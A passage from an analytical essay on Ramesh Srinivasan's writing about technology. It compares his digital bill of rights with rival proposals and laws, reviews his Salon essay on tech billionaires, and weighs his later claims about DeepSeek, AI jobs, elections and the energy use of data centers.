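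They overstated public support. Under the heading "Americans want tech companies regulated," they cited a Gallup poll in which only 48 percent of adults agreed. They also left out the most important practical details: who would carry out the audits and what would happen to a company that failed one.

Payment and auditing also address different problems. Payment treats data as something an individual gives up, so Tisné's objection applies. An audit can find that an algorithm treats a group unfairly, even if every member agreed to share their data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How (Not) to Write a Privacy Law* supports auditing, arguing that individual control rights cannot restrain large-scale data systems, partly because people sign those rights away when they consent. Public auditing is therefore the stronger part of the CNN proposal, provided the auditors are independent and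 have access to the systems.

UCLA summarized the article on its website and, in a second notice, called the proposal "Dr. Srinivasan's Digital Bill of Rights," though he was not the first to suggest one.

### Rival lists and the law

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley whom Srinivasan interviewed for *Beyond the Valley*, had published ten principles in *It's Time for an Internet Bill of Rights* (2018). Khanna drew them up with help from consumer groups and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. In 2021 Nelson and Lander, two leaders of the White House science office, suggested four possible rights in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*. These four rights resemble parts of the CNN list, but there is no evidence that they came from it.

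| Subject | Khanna, 2018 | Srinivasan and Bermudez, 2020 | Nelson and Lander, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Access, consent, correction, security and the right to move data elsewhere | Disclosure and payment | Freedom from pervasive surveillance |
| Algorithms and AI | No unfair discrimination based on personal data | Public audits, and notice of any interaction with AI | Careful audits, and notice when AI influences a decision about civil rights |
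| Competition | A choice of affordable internet providers | Antitrust investigations | None |
| Redress | Legal liability for poor data security | None | Meaningful recourse for people whom an algorithm harms |

Khanna's principles would mostly strengthen people's control over their own data and internet connection. Srinivasan and Bermudez went further in challenging how the companies make money. Nelson and Lander dropped payment and antitrust, but improved on the CNN list by giving people some recourse when an algorithm harms them and by limiting notice to decisions that affect civil rights. This limit is more useful now that AI is part of so many ordinary services, because people who saw a notice at every interaction would soon stop reading them.

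The White House published its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. Its five principles included data privacy, protection from algorithmic discrimination and a human alternative to automated systems. Context's commentary *AI Bill of Rights* criticizes the document for giving no specific direction on protecting workers, especially those in low-wage jobs under algorithmic management. Srinivasan had raised that problem in 2019 with his example of Amazon's warehouses, but he and Bermudez had not included it among their demands either.

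In *Are Digital Bills of Rights A Sound Solution to Conflict*, an essay on the website of the libertarian Cato Institute, Krishna (2023) doubts the whole approach. He asks which rights such bills should grant, how governments would enforce them, and whether they would slow innovation. He does not mention Srinivasan, but his question about enforcement applies directly to the CNN list. His evidence on innovation, that developers quickly found ways around Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, is less relevant. It shows that bans are hard to enforce, but Srinivasan and Bermudez asked for disclosure and audits.

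Krishna also shows how differently politicians use the phrase "digital bill of rights". Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, announced a "Digital Bill of Rights" for Florida in February 2023. It included a ban on TikTok and protection from "unfair censorship". It would also make search engines disclose whether they rank results by political views or for money, which is close to what Srinivasan had asked of Google in 2017.

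Florida enacted a version of the plan later that year, but Congress has not passed any of the national lists, and the White House blueprint was never binding. Gilman (2020) explains that American privacy law relies mainly on companies giving notice and individuals consenting, and that some states have acted because Congress has not. California's privacy statute, which took effect in January 2020, lets residents find out what data a company has collected about them. Other states, including Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut, have since passed privacy laws. Americans' rights over their personal data therefore still depend largely on where they live.

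People in the European Union have had such rights under a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation, since 2018. Thomas Friedman looked to Europe in his New York Times column of 9 February 2021, *Cyberspace Plus Trump Almost Killed Our Democracy. Can Europe Save Us?*, which Srinivasan's website lists among its "Articles." In the Thrive Global essay, Srinivasan had already given a reason to prefer a law to a company's promise. He wrote that Facebook volunteered in 2018 to follow the European rules everywhere, but in the same year worked with legislators and lobbyists to gut a law against scanning people's faces without their consent.

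## Technology leaders' visions of the future and the move to AI, 2020 to 2026

*Tech barons dream of a better world* (2020) is a long Salon essay by Srinivasan and Peter Bloom about what technology billionaires hope to build next. It was published on 30 June, the same month as the CNN article. *The Promise of an Inevitable Tech Future*, a UCLA notice from LA Social Science, calls it a "hybrid academic/journalistic piece." It contains more philosophy than Srinivasan's op-eds and more about AI than any of his earlier articles.

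### Escape from Earth

Srinivasan and Bloom compare faith in technology to the *deus ex machina* of Greek theater, in which a crane lowered an actor playing a god onto the stage to resolve the plot. They argue that billionaires promise a similar rescue by settling people in space, merging minds with computers, and covering the planet with satellite internet and 5G. They name Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Richard Branson as the main investors in space.

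They think these plans leave most people out. Very few people could ever live on Mars, but the public helps pay for the rockets through subsidies and military contracts. In 2018, for example, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, won a $130 million contract to launch an Air Force satellite. A small group of investors decides which technologies to fund, and everyone else has to live with the results. The authors quote Gil Scott-Heron's poem "Whitey on the Moon," whose narrator cannot pay a doctor's bill while the government sends white men into space.

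Their most serious charge is that the billionaires have given up on Earth. Bezos had said that without space exploration "we will eventually end up with a civilization of stasis," and they call him a man "full of fatalism." But Bezos has also said that he wants to move heavy industry into space to protect Earth, which may be impractical but is not a plan to abandon the planet. Musk told the filmmaker Werner Herzog that people should settle other planets before a disaster takes away the means to do so. A person can want that and still want to save Earth, and the piece acknowledges Musk's investments in solar energy. Their question about why so much of Musk's effort goes into Mars is a stronger criticism.

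They base their account of investors' motives on an essay by the technology writer Douglas Rushkoff. Wealthy financiers had paid Rushkoff to speak about the future of technology, but they mostly asked how to survive a collapse of society, including how they could trust their security guards afterward. Rushkoff concluded that for such people the future of technology is about "escape." What a few unnamed investors asked at a private meeting is poor evidence of what Bezos or Musk believes.

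The essay predicted that satellite networks such as Musk's Starlink would first serve financial traders, ships, airlines and phone companies, and would be unlikely to help people without internet access. Starlink instead began selling home internet within months and now has millions of customers, many of them in rural areas. The essay's objection that poor people probably couldn't afford the service is still fair. Its prediction that the satellites would crowd the space around Earth was correct. Starlink had about 500 in orbit at the time and now has many thousands.

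### Old remedies and a new right

Srinivasan and Bloom wanted technology to be funded differently, and wanted less distance between its developers and the people who have to live with it. They asked why the public celebrates Musk and not Eric Lundgren, a Los Angeles entrepreneur who built a business on repairing electronic waste. They wrote that Lundgren went to prison "all because he was actually innovating." The charges he pleaded guilty to concerned some 28,000 copied Microsoft Windows restore discs with imitation Dell labels, not his repair of computers, though many people thought the prison sentence harsh.

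The essay also calls for a digital bill of rights "for the world," which adds better regulation for communities that want to build their own phone and internet networks, as the villages in Oaxaca had done. The authors suggested that such communities could reuse the older base stations that companies were tearing down to make way for 5G. This is more practical than most of the proposals on the CNN list, because the equipment already exists and many villages could run it with free software.

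An article in Salon returned to basic income and the idea of an Uber that shares its value with drivers, but its authors overstated how much progress these ideas had made. They wrote that basic income had become a reality around the world during the pandemic, at least temporarily, but most governments had made emergency payments that were brief or limited to certain groups. They also wrote that more than two-thirds of Americans supported regulating or breaking up technology monopolies. Less than three weeks earlier, Srinivasan had cited a poll in which 48 percent supported more regulation.

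### Machine minds and "safe" AI

Srinivasan and Bloom reject the idea that a computer can reproduce a mind. They object to the term "neural network," the name for a kind of computer model loosely inspired by brain cells, because scientists do not fully understand how brain cells produce learning. They also criticize the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, saying he thought a computer with enough common-sense rules could model the mind. That view is closer to other AI projects of the period than to Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, in which he describes a mind made up of many simple processes, none of them intelligent on its own.

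The objection to rules hardly applies to today's language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text. Srinivasan has since adapted his criticism to them. According to UCLA, he complained at a 2026 conference in Qatar about technologies that "treat human intelligence as correlation," meaning pattern matching.

The essay is out of date in saying that no AI had ever passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a person that it is human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with both a person and a language model. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a character. This does not prove that a machine can be conscious, which Srinivasan and Bloom mainly doubted, but it means they can no longer use the test as evidence.

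The essay also comes closer than Srinivasan's other articles to discussing AI escaping human control. The authors describe the Singularity, a predicted moment when computers overtake people in physical and mental ability, and say it could lead to "perhaps even the extinction of humans altogether." They mostly attack the belief that the Singularity is inevitable, then ask whether anyone should keep building toward it, given such concerns.

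Their example is Musk, who had warned that AI could overtake people. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others to develop AI safely, and funded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. "But what is safe, and who defines it?" the authors ask. They do not mention that Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. They also treat Musk's phrase "go along for the ride" as advice to give in to AI, but Musk meant that implants would let people keep up with it. Still, it is reasonable to ask why someone so worried about AI helps to build it, especially since Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023.

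Srinivasan and Bloom do not say how likely they think human extinction is, or how engineers could keep control of a very capable system. They doubt that a machine that feels no pain can act within a moral code, but they do not consider whether it could still follow rules reliably. Their question about who defines safety is important, but it is separate from the technical question of control, because a public debate could settle what AI systems should be allowed to do without ensuring that they stay within those limits. Srinivasan's later interviews do not address these omissions; they deal with surveillance, jobs, misinformation and energy.

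### Few signed articles after 2020

Srinivasan seems to have published very little signed opinion writing since the Salon essay. The only article from 2021 to 2026 that is clearly his is an op-ed for The Mercury News, a San Jose newspaper. The "Articles" page on his website stops in February 2021 and omits that op-ed, so there may be others.

It is unclear whether Srinivasan wrote two more pieces. UCLA Magazine published *Anxieties Over Automation* on 22 June 2020, eight days before the Salon essay. It may be an essay or an interview; his website lists it under "Articles" but uses that label loosely. The site also links to *How wealthy tech entrepreneurs seek to shape politics, culture and the future*, posted in March 2026 under the name Tulin Chang-Maltepe, who may only have added the link. An extract on the news aggregator Briefly comes from a discussion of *Gilded Rage*, a book by the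 journalist Jacob Silverman about how Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and other rich men became "messianic ideologues." The Salon essay covers a similar subject, but that does not prove that Srinivasan wrote this piece.

For most of this period, the only sources for Srinivasan's views on AI are talks and interviews, in which he had less chance to check a figure or qualify a claim than he did in writing.

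### Talks and interviews on AI

In a video talk for Big Think, recorded when *Beyond the Valley* was new, Srinivasan told business leaders to stop thinking of AI as neutral. He repeated his argument from Quartz that technology carries its designers' values, and added that AI systems can reproduce society's inequalities because they learn from data about an unequal world. A system trained on a bank's past decisions, for instance, may learn to refuse the same people the bank used to refuse. This is a better argument than the one in Quartz because it does not depend on what engineers think. He also said that people deal with AI systems all the time without knowing it, a point that became the demand for notice in the CNN article.

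UCLA summarized a series of interviews Srinivasan gave in early 2025. Several were about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a language model to rival ChatGPT. Srinivasan told Democracy Now! that DeepSeek had developed the model for $6 million, compared with the hundreds of billions planned for projects such as Stargate. He credited the open-source community, the programmers who share their work for others to use and improve.

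The comparison is misleading. DeepSeek had said that its figure of about $5.6 million covered only the computing time for training one model and excluded earlier research and experiments. Stargate is a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, which would train and run many models over several years. Srinivasan also gave outside developers too much credit. DeepSeek built on published research and shared software, but its own staff trained the model.

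He was right about the larger point, that a company could come close to the leading models for much less money. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are still Chinese and are some months behind the strongest American ones. But he also expected Silicon Valley to learn that it did not need "astronomical funds," and American companies have since spent much more.

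He saw little proof that Stargate would create the jobs its backers promised. In Qatar a year later he was still asking, "What jobs? Where?" The question is fair, since a data center needs many workers to build it but few to run it. His doubt about the jobs the AI industry said it would create also went further than his 2019 op-ed on automation, in which he worried about the jobs machines would replace.

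When governments and companies met in Paris for an AI summit in February 2025, Srinivasan told the BBC that he applauded the European approach. He wanted Europe to invest in AI while accounting for its drawbacks in energy use, labor and surveillance, and to set enforceable standards. He said that both American and Chinese companies collect data indiscriminately, and that only Europeans have much transparency about it. His hopes for Europe now look optimistic, because that November the European Commission proposed delaying some of the main obligations in the EU's AI law.

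Other comments continue his earlier writing about social media. He told the BBC that people in Los Angeles had not known what to trust during the January 2025 wildfires, because algorithms favor inflammatory posts. He was also troubled that the billionaires who own the largest platforms had become so close to President Trump. More recently he spoke to CalMatters, a California news site, about AI-generated political messages. According to UCLA's *How AI is reshaping California election advertising*, he wanted more oversight of how companies use personal data to target voters, a concern he had raised in 2019 over Cambridge Analytica.

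UCLA's *California’s billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters* reports Srinivasan's comments to the Los Angeles Times on a campaign over a proposed tax on billionaires. He warned that personalized feeds and AI could leave voters with very different information. Limits on personal data would not address every kind of political persuasion, because a campaign can pay a popular influencer without knowing anything about the people who will watch. Requiring influencers to disclose such payments would do more to address this kind of persuasion.

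In the 2025 interviews, Srinivasan described the patterns that AI systems find as "exquisite" and said they could help predict climate threats and discover drugs. But he warned that a system with incomplete data might recommend a cancer drug that worsens a patient's heart condition.

### The environmental argument

The Mercury News op-ed appeared under a headline that began "AI is destroying our planet" and called for limits on the technology's growth. Srinivasan wrote it with Emily Jacobi, who runs Awana Digital, a nonprofit that works with people defending their land in the Amazon. UCLA lists him as a member of Awana Digital's board.

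He and Bloom had already raised environmental objections to 5G in Salon, writing that it would double or triple the energy that mobile networks use and turn working equipment into waste. By 2026 he was making a similar case against AI. He told the Daily Bruin (2026), UCLA's student newspaper, that AI servers need drinking water for cooling and rare earth minerals for faster chips. In Qatar he said that AI would use more energy than India by 2034.

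That last claim is too strong as worded. Electricity makes up less than half of the energy India uses, and forecasts of this size usually cover electricity for all data centers, not AI alone. India's consumption is also growing quickly, so the comparison depends on whether he meant India now or in 2034.

The 60 biggest American data centers under construction in August 2026 could produce 101.5 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, according to *AI is already damaging human life. We gave it a head start* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday. That would be less than 2 percent of the country's current greenhouse gas emissions. It is a lot for 60 sites and a good reason to require cleaner power, but it does not justify saying that AI is destroying the planet.

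The environmental argument is also in tension with his praise for DeepSeek. A more efficient model needs less energy for each answer, but lower prices may lead people to ask for so many more answers that total energy use rises. His older remedies, cooperatives and payment for data, would change who profits from AI, but they would not prevent that rise or reduce the carbon that data centers emit.
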